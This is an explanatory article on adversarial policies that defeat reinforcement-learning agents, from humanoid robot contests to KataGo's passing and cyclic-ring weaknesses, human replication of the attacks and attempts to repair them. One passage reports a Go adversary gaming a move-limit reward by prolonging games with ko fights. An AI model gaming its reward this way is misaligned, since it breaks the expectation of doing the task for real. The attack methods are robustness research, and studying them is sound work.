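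In both clear successes, the adversary was a blocker or goalie, which wins if nothing happens, so it only had to make the other side malfunction. Gleave told Filan (2020) that the team tried both kicker and goalie early on and chose the goalie because it worked a little better. He suspected that an adversarial kicker exists but would be harder to train, because it would have to topple the goalie and then get up and score. In sumo, where neither side wins by default, the adversary typically did no better than a normal opponent.

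### Blinding the victim

If the adversary wins only through what the victim sees, a victim that cannot see it should be safe. Gleave and colleagues tested this without changing the victim's network. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a contest.

In You Shall Not Pass, the blinded runner beat the adversary 99 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the runner that could see. But against the normal blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent.

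These results are non-transitive, and the cycle has four players because runners only play against blockers. The seeing runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blind runner, the blind runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the seeing runner. So the adversary is not simply a better blocker. A runner that used its information well could never do worse with more of it, because it could ignore what it saw.

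An independent replication, Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, confirms part of this. Its adversaries won 71 percent of contests in You Shall Not Pass and 81 percent in Kick and Defend, and its blinded runner recovered to win 99 percent. In the other contests, blinding made the victims worse against every opponent. The team attributes this to those victims seeing the opponent's position relative to their own. Holding that value fixed makes the opponent seem to move with the victim, and the team believes the original experiment corrected for this. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend toward recovery in their other contests, but the recovery is best established for one runner in one contest.

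### Why the victims go wrong

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victim's network, the 128 numbers that its inner layers compute at each step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from play against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations from other contests were under that model.

The adversary produced less probable activations than any other opponent. Except in sumo, normal opponents that the model had not seen produced activations nearly as probable as those it was fitted to. This fits the earlier explanation of why agents judge rare positions badly.

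But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the victims' losses. An opponent that moves at random produced activations in the victim almost as improbable as those the adversary produced, but it won less than 1 percent of contests in You Shall Not Pass. So most unfamiliar inputs are harmless to these victims, and the adversary's training found some of the few harmful ones.

The attack's success also seems to depend on how much of the victim's input the adversary controls. The attack worked far less well in Sumo Ants, where the adversary's joint positions take up 15 numbers in the victim's input, than with humanoids, where they take up 24. But as Gleave pointed out to Filan, an ant is also much harder to topple because it has four legs and a low centre of gravity.

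*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) gives cleaner evidence from a game called Simple Push, in which one agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. The usual attack failed in this game, but it succeeded once the agents could send each other one of 50 symbols at each step. Although the symbols had no effect on how anything moved, they gave the adversary more ways to produce inputs that the victim handled badly.

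### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. After another 20 million steps of training in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner that spent half of its contests against the normal blocker kept most of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from just under 50 percent to 57 percent.

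They then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. A new adversary beat it 88 percent of the time and beat the original runner in 76 percent of contests. It used a different method, lying on the ground where the runner would trip over it. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) takes this change in method as a sign that the retrained runner is meaningfully more robust. That seems partly fair, since tripping a runner is a form of blocking. But the runner still lost as often as before, and the experiment stopped after one round of retraining.

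Czempin and Gleave suspected that training against a single adversary was too narrow, so they trained agents against populations of opponents and then attacked them with new adversaries. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two agents score by hitting each other with a beam, the attack on ordinary self-play agents took on average less than 60 percent of the victim's training time. Agents trained against 20 to 80 opponents took longer to beat, and larger populations generally helped, but adversaries still beat them eventually. In Simple Push, training against two opponents was enough to stop the adversary from doing better than a normal opponent. Training against n opponents takes n + 1 times as much computation as self-play, or 81 times as much for 80 opponents. The developers of agents for Dota 2, StarCraft II and football have trained against many opponents on a much larger scale.

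### Were the victims just weak?

The victims may have lost partly because they were weak players. Gleave conceded to Filan that the robots were pretty good kickers but were "not about to win the World Cup". In the table, the kickers sometimes failed in 30 to 50 percent of attempts against a goalie that was doing nothing useful. The victims also had no tree search, which Gleave expected would make an attack much harder, because the adversary would have to fool a program that can calculate the consequences of a bad move.

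Weakness doesn't explain the results, though. A weak runner should lose to good blockers and beat terrible ones. This runner won about half its contests against a competent blocker and nearly all against a limp one, but lost 86 percent to an opponent that never got up. The objection is stronger against the claim that more capable agents would share the problem, which the robot experiments could not settle. Wang and colleagues later settled it for Go, where their adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo using search at superhuman settings.

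### Later attacks, and what the attackers may do

More recent work on small agents often gives the attacker extra powers. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three humanoid contests, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes the adversary's reward. In each round, GPT-4o wrote four candidate rewards, the researchers trained an adversary on each, and GPT-4o started the next round from the best one. After four rounds, the sumo adversary had a dense reward for balance, control of the ring and unsettling the victim.

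In a second stage, the attacker looks for critical states, moments when a mistake by the victim is especially damaging. It does this by replacing some of the victim's actions with random ones and observing the results. In You Shall Not Pass, random actions at the critical states raised the victim's failure rate from 52 to 79 percent, while the same number of random actions at arbitrary moments raised it only to 57 percent. The adversary then trains further, with a bonus for slightly changing what the victim sees at critical states in ways that greatly change what the victim does.

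The finished adversary won 65 percent of contests in Sumo Humans, 85 percent in You Shall Not Pass and 91 percent in Kick and Defend. When Jiang and colleagues ran the 2019 method themselves, it won 37, 51 and 68 percent. But Gleave and colleagues had reported 86 and 93 percent for that method in the last two contests, so it isn't clear that the new method produces stronger attacks than the old one's best. The results do show that an attacker with a sparse reward can miss a weakness that a better-guided attacker finds.

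During the contest, this adversary affects the victim only through its own legal moves. Unlike a legal player, it also sees everything the victim observes, and preparing it requires a copy of the victim whose actions the attacker can override.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) goes much further and lets the attacker delete the victim's legal actions. The victims are self-play agents for small poker games and grid worlds. The simplest poker game has only a jack, a queen and a king. When the victim faced a bet with the jack, the worst card, the attacker learned to remove the option to fold, so the victim had to call. When the victim held the king, the best card, the attacker removed the option to call, so the victim had to fold.

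In Kujur's largest game, with 40 cards, the victim lost 0.09 units per hand without interference, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when an attacker chose which actions to remove. This attacker could see the victim's hidden cards. In a smaller game, an attacker that saw only public information still did more damage than random removal.

Further training did not help the victims. In that smaller game, a victim that had been breaking even lost 0.58 per hand when the deletions began and 2.65 per hand after training with them in place. The opponent was also learning during that time, and a player whose moves are forced is easy to exploit.

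Doing this would require control of the platform that runs the agents, since a poker player cannot, within the rules, take away an opponent's right to fold. Kujur's losses also don't measure exploitability, because a perfect player forced to fold a king would lose money too.

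## KataGo beaten by a player that amateurs beat

The robot experiments left open whether an agent would fail in the same way if it was far stronger than people and used search to check its moves. KataGo was a demanding test because its training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one data-centre graphics processor, and Go players had been analysing their games with it since 2019. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found two weaknesses that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited before.

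### The rules of Go

Stones of one colour connected along the board's lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. When two opposing groups can each survive only by capturing the other, the players race to fill liberties, and one wasted move can decide which group is captured.

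A group lives if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties while the other is open. A group that cannot make two eyes, escape or win a capturing race is dead, even while its stones remain on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computer Go, skip this step and count every stone on the board as alive. An empty area scores for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

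The difference can be large. Suppose White has surrounded an area of 100 intersections and Black has one hopeless stone inside it. In a game between people, White removes the stone and scores 100 points. Under Tromp-Taylor, the 99 empty intersections touch both colours and count for neither player, while Black gets a point for the stone. White can prevent this by capturing the stone before passing, and loses no points by doing so, because White's stones score as much as the empty intersections they fill.

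### How the adversary learns

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but trained it on games against a frozen KataGo network. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have trained it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's tree search also treats the two sides differently, drawing each of KataGo's replies at random using the probabilities from KataGo's own network. Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that wins unless KataGo finds the one correct reply, in which case it loses, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 10 percent. An ordinary AlphaZero search, once it finds the correct reply, spends most of its visits there, and the trap's value falls towards −1. In the adversary's search, nine visits in ten follow a wrong reply, so the trap has a value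 of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The adversary's search therefore looks for moves that KataGo in particular will answer badly, including moves that an ordinary search would reject because a good opponent would refute them.

KataGo normally searches too, so its network alone predicts its moves imperfectly. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that runs KataGo's complete search for each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's tree. If KataGo uses 100 visits per move, the adversary's search then takes 100 times as much computation. This helped an early version of the adversary, but the finished one did so well using only KataGo's network that running the complete search brought no improvement in the range they could test, up to 128 visits for KataGo.

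The adversary starts from random weights and would lose almost every game to a strong KataGo, so it would learn very little from the results alone. One remedy is to train it on KataGo's extra predictions too, so that it learns something even when it loses. The other is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After it reached the strongest network, Wang and colleagues could make the task harder by giving KataGo more search.

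### The passing attack

The first adversary played against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which ran without search. Without search, the network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary used 600 visits per move and won 99.9 percent of games. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

In one example game, the adversary holds the bottom-right corner and has stones scattered across the top left, where KataGo is in control. A human would expect KataGo to win easily. But KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores for its corner, and KataGo gets nothing for the empty intersections in the top left because the adversary's stones are still there.

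A Go player could reasonably object, as with Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero, that KataGo had won and the adversary merely exploited a rule people don't use. KataGo controlled the board and needed only to clear away some dead stones. But its developers had trained it under the Tromp-Taylor rules, and Wang and colleagues had set it to play by them, so passing turned a win into a loss by the standard of its own reward. This was a real misjudgement, but it doesn't reveal much about KataGo's skill at Go.

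When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the adversary using its normal search won only 15 percent of games, but it won 88 percent when it simulated KataGo's search in full.

Wang and colleagues answered the objection by removing the weakness and attacking again. They added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory the opponent can never take. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

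### The cyclic attack

A new adversary, trained from scratch against the patched KataGo, learned to capture a cyclic group, a chain of KataGo's stones that closes into a ring. Finding this weakness took about 14 percent as much computation as was spent on KataGo, and over a hundred times as much as the passing attack. The adversary trained first against an early network that did not search, then against progressively harder opponents, up to the strongest network at 131,072 visits.

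The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The unpatched version lost about as often as the patched one, so the patch did not create the weakness.

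More search helps KataGo, but only modestly for the computation it takes. Its win rate rose from 2.7 percent at 4,096 visits to 28 percent at ten million, about 2,400 times as much search. The second figure comes from only 50 games, so it is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and would need more than a week to play a game of 350 moves. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits. Its success seems to depend on exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than looking further ahead.

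Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple opponents that followed fixed rules, but these did not work as well. One, called Edge, won almost half its games as White against the unpatched KataGo, but none of these opponents did well against the patched version.

### How KataGo loses a game

In one of the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary played Black against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won by 108.5 points after 373 moves, capturing 56 stones to KataGo's 3.

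The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how such a win happens. The adversary first builds a small group, with barely enough room for two eyes, inside an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring. These outer stones don't need two eyes, as long as they keep the ring from escaping.

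The ring is now caught between two sets of the adversary's stones. KataGo cannot capture the inner group, which is alive, so it must make two eyes with the ring, break out, or capture some of the surrounding stones. If the ring has twelve liberties left, the adversary needs twelve moves to fill them, so early on there is plenty of time to save the ring. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere, often making small, slack moves like those AlphaGo made when it was far ahead.

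For most of a typical game, KataGo's value estimate puts its chance of winning above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, which is too late to save the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues picked at random, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, in which the players repeatedly capture and recapture a single stone. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

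KataGo usually loses the game if it loses the ring. Each captured stone takes a point from KataGo and opens an intersection that the adversary can claim, a difference of two points. If the adversary claims all the space, capturing 56 stones shifts the score by about 112 points, roughly the whole margin in the sample game.

KataGo fails to defend 56 stones because its network rates them as safe, apparently because of how the network handles rings. Its slack moves look like those AlphaGo played because it ignored the margin of victory. But KataGo's search also counts the score, so it would favor saving the stones if the network rated them as in danger, even in a game KataGo is sure to win.

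The adversary has little skill beyond this trick, so it loses badly when the trick fails. The website shows 18 games against KataGo with search. The adversary won 14 of them by 47.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other four by 127.5 to 282.5 points, on a board with 361 intersections. A strong player who lost to KataGo would normally lose by far less.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues then ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs built on AlphaZero's method. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

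These win rates are low, but they are much too high for a player that loses to novices. One of the attack's designers, commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, calculated that someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated among the top 250 players in the world. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, and the other programs kept playing different ones.

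Wu, KataGo's creator, reports in the same discussion that he gave Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo test positions containing rings. All three misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo did. He thinks the adversary did worse against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo mainly because it had not trained against them. That seems right, since a human who could adapt to the opponent did far better.

That player was Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang and colleagues' team and a strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. He studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack himself, with no computer to help him choose moves. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, lists his results:

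- He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program and at the time the strongest one available on the online Go server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.
- He beat the same program after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine.
- He beat a newer KataGo network, which used 100,000 visits per move.
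- He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai as well. So the adversary's strategy was a general plan that people can understand and adapt, not just a fixed sequence of moves that defeats one network.

### The amateur who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, won both of his games against the cyclic adversary, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He also won both games against the passing adversary, each by more than 250 points. The test was slightly unfair to the adversaries, because their search modeled him as a copy of KataGo with a single visit per move. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of him would have changed the result, because the cyclic adversary transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo. The finished adversary beat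 a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but did badly against a much earlier one. The team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where other novices beat it.

These results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single rating scale can describe this, because the adversary's 97 percent win rate against KataGo should place it far above any human, yet it loses to beginners.

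Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice self-play may fail to converge in games with rock-paper-scissors cycles like this one. However, Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that in games like Go, such cycles become less common as skill increases. If so, they should mostly affect weak players early in training, and a program as strong as KataGo should no longer be vulnerable to them.

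Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against this claim, and they are right that KataGo's strength did not protect it. But strong Go programs may well rank fairly neatly when they play each other, and the results don't contradict this narrower claim. The adversary is a poor player in general, and self-play between strong players gives KataGo little practice against anything like it. A program that beats good opponents can therefore still lose to a bad one trained specifically to beat it.

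### The earlier attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues developed their attack at about the same time. Their attacker used a similar search method, and they increased the victim's search as training went on. The attacker won 90 percent of games against their copy of AlphaZero when the copy played without search, and 65 percent when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the copy with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

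Their result suggested that a strong Go program could have an exploitable weakness. Wang and colleagues provided much stronger evidence. They attacked a publicly available program, beat it at search levels where it was clearly strong, and showed that people could repeat the attack by hand.

In both projects, the attack led the victim to pass when it should have kept playing. This may be because an adversary rewarded only for winning tends to settle on the easiest weakness it finds. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic weakness only because they fixed the first one and repeated the attack, which is a good reason not to judge an agent by a single round of testing.

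Lan and colleagues (2022) added two stones to the board and made KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. The stones barely changed the winning chance that KataGo computed with 800 visits. This is weaker evidence of a practical problem, because an opponent cannot add stones at will. The added stones also altered the recent moves that KataGo's network receives as input, which implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

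### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Those games are a better measure of how well KataGo plays ordinary Go than Pelrine's wins, which provide almost no evidence of it.

Shin had a two-stone handicap in every game. A Korean report on the first game, 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026), describes a handicap that changes with the results, but reports on the second and third games also give it as two stones. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to a Chinese account of the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

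Lantz, in *go lives*, calls two stones only a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. In points the advantage is substantial, about 17 according to 羊城晚报. A Hong Kong report, 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), gives Shin an opening lead of 18.5 points and a 99 percent chance of winning the third game. The 99 percent figure presumably depends on both sides playing about equally well from then on. Shin had the same two stones in the first game and had to resign.

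He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If the estimates of his opening lead from the handicap are right, KataGo outplayed him in both games, recovering about 12 points of that lead in the second and 7 in the third.

There is no sign that Shin used a known exploit. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, a long, intricate corner opening. One of the attack's designers, in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, lists this opening among the older weaknesses of Go programs, but adds that developers had already countered it. Shin chose it because it settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He told reporters that this plan had worked, but that he came under great pressure in the middle of the game and at one point thought he was losing. His lead shrank during the game, when an exploit should have increased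 it.

According to 信報, the third game had no fierce fighting in the middle and was decided mainly by territory. The margins are also evidence against a cyclic attack, which usually wins by around 100 points. KataGo had also been training on positions with rings for more than three years by then, with mixed success.

So under these conditions the best human player was a little less than two stones weaker than KataGo. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, and the time limits favoured Shin. Still, the world's best player needed a two-stone start against KataGo, while a strong amateur with the right plan could give a KataGo-based program nine stones and win.

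PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it years earlier without a handicap. Shin's win was arguably harder, because he won by playing good Go.

### What "superhuman" means

KataGo is superhuman in that it would beat anyone who plays normal Go against it on even terms. But the cyclic attack shows that it could not beat every strategy a person could carry out. People often take the first ability as evidence of the second, which was a fairly natural assumption before these attacks.

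*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that if strong human players can reliably beat the best programs, the programs are not superhuman. A commenter on the post objected that the humans were using a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found, using up to 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's own training. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and we still credit the player with the win. This seems fair about the result, since Pelrine had to recognise the right moment and choose every move himself. But the commenter is right about the discovery, since people might never have found the weakness through millions of ordinary games.

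People's habits against strong programs may have helped to hide this weakness. 羊城晚报 observes that when an AI leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents assume it has an answer ready and tend to avoid the fight. That is usually wise against KataGo, but it also means that few players would have tried to capture a ring of stones that KataGo had left undefended.

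## Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones, and attempts to repair it

Nobody fully understands why KataGo's network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe. Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network has learned a local procedure for judging whether a group lives, and that this procedure fails when the group forms a ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested part of this idea along with three possible repairs. Extra training stopped the attacks that KataGo had practised against, but newly trained adversaries beat all three repaired programs.

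### Local rules and closed loops

The KataGo networks in these experiments were convolutional, which means each layer calculates the values at a board point from the previous layer's values at nearby points. Information about a distant stone therefore takes many layers to reach that point. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he added components that let a single layer use information from the whole board. They made KataGo much stronger, but it still misjudged rings.

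A simple procedure shows how a local calculation could fail. Suppose each stone in a group passes a count of eyes to its neighbour in each direction, adding any eye it touches to the count it received from the other side. In a straight chain with one eye, the total at every stone is correctly one, and the group needs two to live. In a ring, the count from that same eye reaches the far side from both directions, so the total there is two and the group is wrongly classed as alive. This only illustrates the kind of error Wu has in mind, and KataGo's network may do something quite different.

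In the interview, Wu gives the example of a false eye, an eye whose surrounding stones are not securely connected, so the opponent can capture some of them and destroy it. Players often identify one by a shortcut, counting an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The shortcut fails for the two-headed dragon, a loop with two eyes that both look false. The stones around each eye are connected through the rest of the loop, so both eyes are real and the group lives. Here the shortcut makes a living ring look dead, whereas in the cyclic attack KataGo evaluates a dying ring as safe, but the example still shows that a rule can work on almost every group and fail on loops.

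Such a rule can survive training because rings are rare in self-play. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repair experiments, Wu points out that ring fights vary widely. The ring may be large or small and have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled, and each group involved may have a different number of liberties. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn them decently. That learning does not transfer well enough to rings. Wu told Go Magic that people can usually pick up the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

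### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations. They took three positions with a ring, which was dead in two and alive in one, and made the smallest change that would break it, either moving one stone a single space or swapping the colour of one stone or of two adjacent ones. The best move, the player in the lead and the status of the groups stayed mostly the same. Then, without any search, they compared the activations for the intact and broken rings in versions of KataGo from before and after it began to train on rings.

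A comparison like this can show where in the network a closed ring makes a difference, but not why the network rates a doomed ring as safe. Three positions are also a small sample, given how many kinds of ring Wu describes. He told Go Magic that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### Three repairs and the attacks on them

If KataGo misjudges rings because it has seen too few, training on more of them should help. If the cause is convolution, a different kind of network should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested both possibilities by using Wang and colleagues' method to train new adversaries against each repaired program. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move.

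| Repaired program | New attack | Adversary's win rate, by the program's visits | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last of the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
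| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, after opening passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The transformer's figure is high because the transformer itself had little training. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so even the attacks at 512 visits beat a program stronger than any human in ordinary play.

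### Training from hand-made positions

Wu began this repair in December 2022. He wrote out positions based on the cyclic attack and started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from them. As players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged, he added those, until the share reached a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from these positions to the end of the game, so it learns from the result whether the ring survived.

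The original adversary's win rate fell to 0 percent. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Later retraining brought the win rate against KataGo back to as much as 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computation as was used to train the defended program.

The repair still had some effect. The ring adversary that beat the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had made many other shapes ineffective, leaving the adversary only a narrow set that worked.

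They also looked for a different kind of weakness by starting an adversary from an early stage of Wang and colleagues' training, before it had learned the ring attack. This produced the gift attack, which depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The rule stops players from repeating captures forever.

In the gift attack, KataGo has one stone in a space next to an adversary group that is all but certain to die. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo could normally recapture that stone by replaying one of its own, but this would return the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. The superko rule forbids this repetition, so KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next move to complete a second eye, which saves the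 group.

In a sample game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and kept making such offers. One at move 344 revived a group, and another at move 366 revived a second group and put the adversary ahead. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

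The blunder is strange, because KataGo had trained with superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. KataGo would not have gained anything from the gift under other rules either. Wu reports below *Beyond the Board* that changing the superko rule did not change the network's outputs in these positions. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, since superko almost never affects the right move and the same shape is harmless in most real games. The gift attack is therefore another failure in a rare position where a few exact moves matter, though it involves no ring.

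The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so the adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches with more than about 1,024 visits. A doomed ring is harder to detect by search because the decisive mistake can come long before the capture.

Tseng and colleagues initially trained the gift adversary with a reward that ended very long games at a move limit and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until 59 percent of them reached the limit, and the researchers worried that it was being credited with winning games it would have lost if they had been played out. The share fell to 22 percent when they counted these games as losses, and to zero when they scored them as worse than any ordinary loss.

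In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring adversary, which learned to build a larger, oblong ring and beat the May 2024 network in most games, even at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), compared with the about 41,500 KataGo had used by then.

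Pelrine, the strong amateur who had carried out the original attack by hand, tried the new attacks against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. The narrower ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. It worked when his last threat against the ring also threatened to capture other stones, which gave the move another plausible purpose. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

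### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the rings that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this nine times.

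KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each adversary at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It rarely won every game, even though the adversaries were otherwise terrible players. It also became somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The final version lost 66 percent of its games to the unrepaired 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits.

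The adversaries kept finding new kinds of rings. One filled the ring with a very large group, later ones used ko fights inside it, and the last put a small diamond of four stones in the middle. A person defends against all of these the same way, by capturing the group inside before losing the ring. KataGo had to learn them one at a time, which is the best evidence for Wu's view that it does not form a general idea of a ring. The last adversary never trained against opponents using more than 512 visits, but it still won 42 percent of games against opponents using 65,536.

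An adversary from the same series might be unusually well adapted to its opponent, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two others without access to the versions from earlier rounds. One started from the early stage that had produced the gift attack, but it also ended up attacking rings. It gets KataGo to build part of its ring from bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. These are normally strong because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the player can connect the pairs by playing in the other.

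*Iterated adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, shows a game in which the adversary threatened to split such a joint. KataGo connected it at move 222, which allowed the adversary to capture the whole ring at move 223. KataGo missed this immediate reply even though it was using 512 visits per move. It could have saved itself by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left hanging.

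The other new adversary passes several times at the start of the game. A default setting discouraged KataGo from passing in reply. When KataGo played White, passing would have ended the game and won it, because White gets extra points for moving second. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, so the 91 percent in the table is partly due to the setting.

Both of these adversaries won only 4 or 5 percent of games at 4,096 visits, but the last adversary of the series shows that nine rounds had not made KataGo safe when it searches deeply. A stalled training run also doesn't prove that no attack exists. Wang and colleagues' original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

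### Replacing the convolutional network

The cyclic attack works on several Go programs, which very probably all use convolutional networks. To test whether convolution causes the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead. It divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in every layer each patch can draw on any other, however distant. The network had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself, in a process otherwise much like KataGo's. Training took 563 GPU-days.

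The program was strong enough for the test to be meaningful. At 32,768 visits its estimated rating was 3,863, close to the human record of 3,877. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, it also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening, an old weakness of KataGo's that Wu had fixed by adding positions to its training. The transformer had not trained on those positions and apparently developed the same weakness independently.

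The transformer also developed the weakness to rings. The original adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5 percent of games against this one at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, where the transformer's estimated rating is above any human's. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of his new attacks. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and showed no sign of shrinking as the transformer got stronger.

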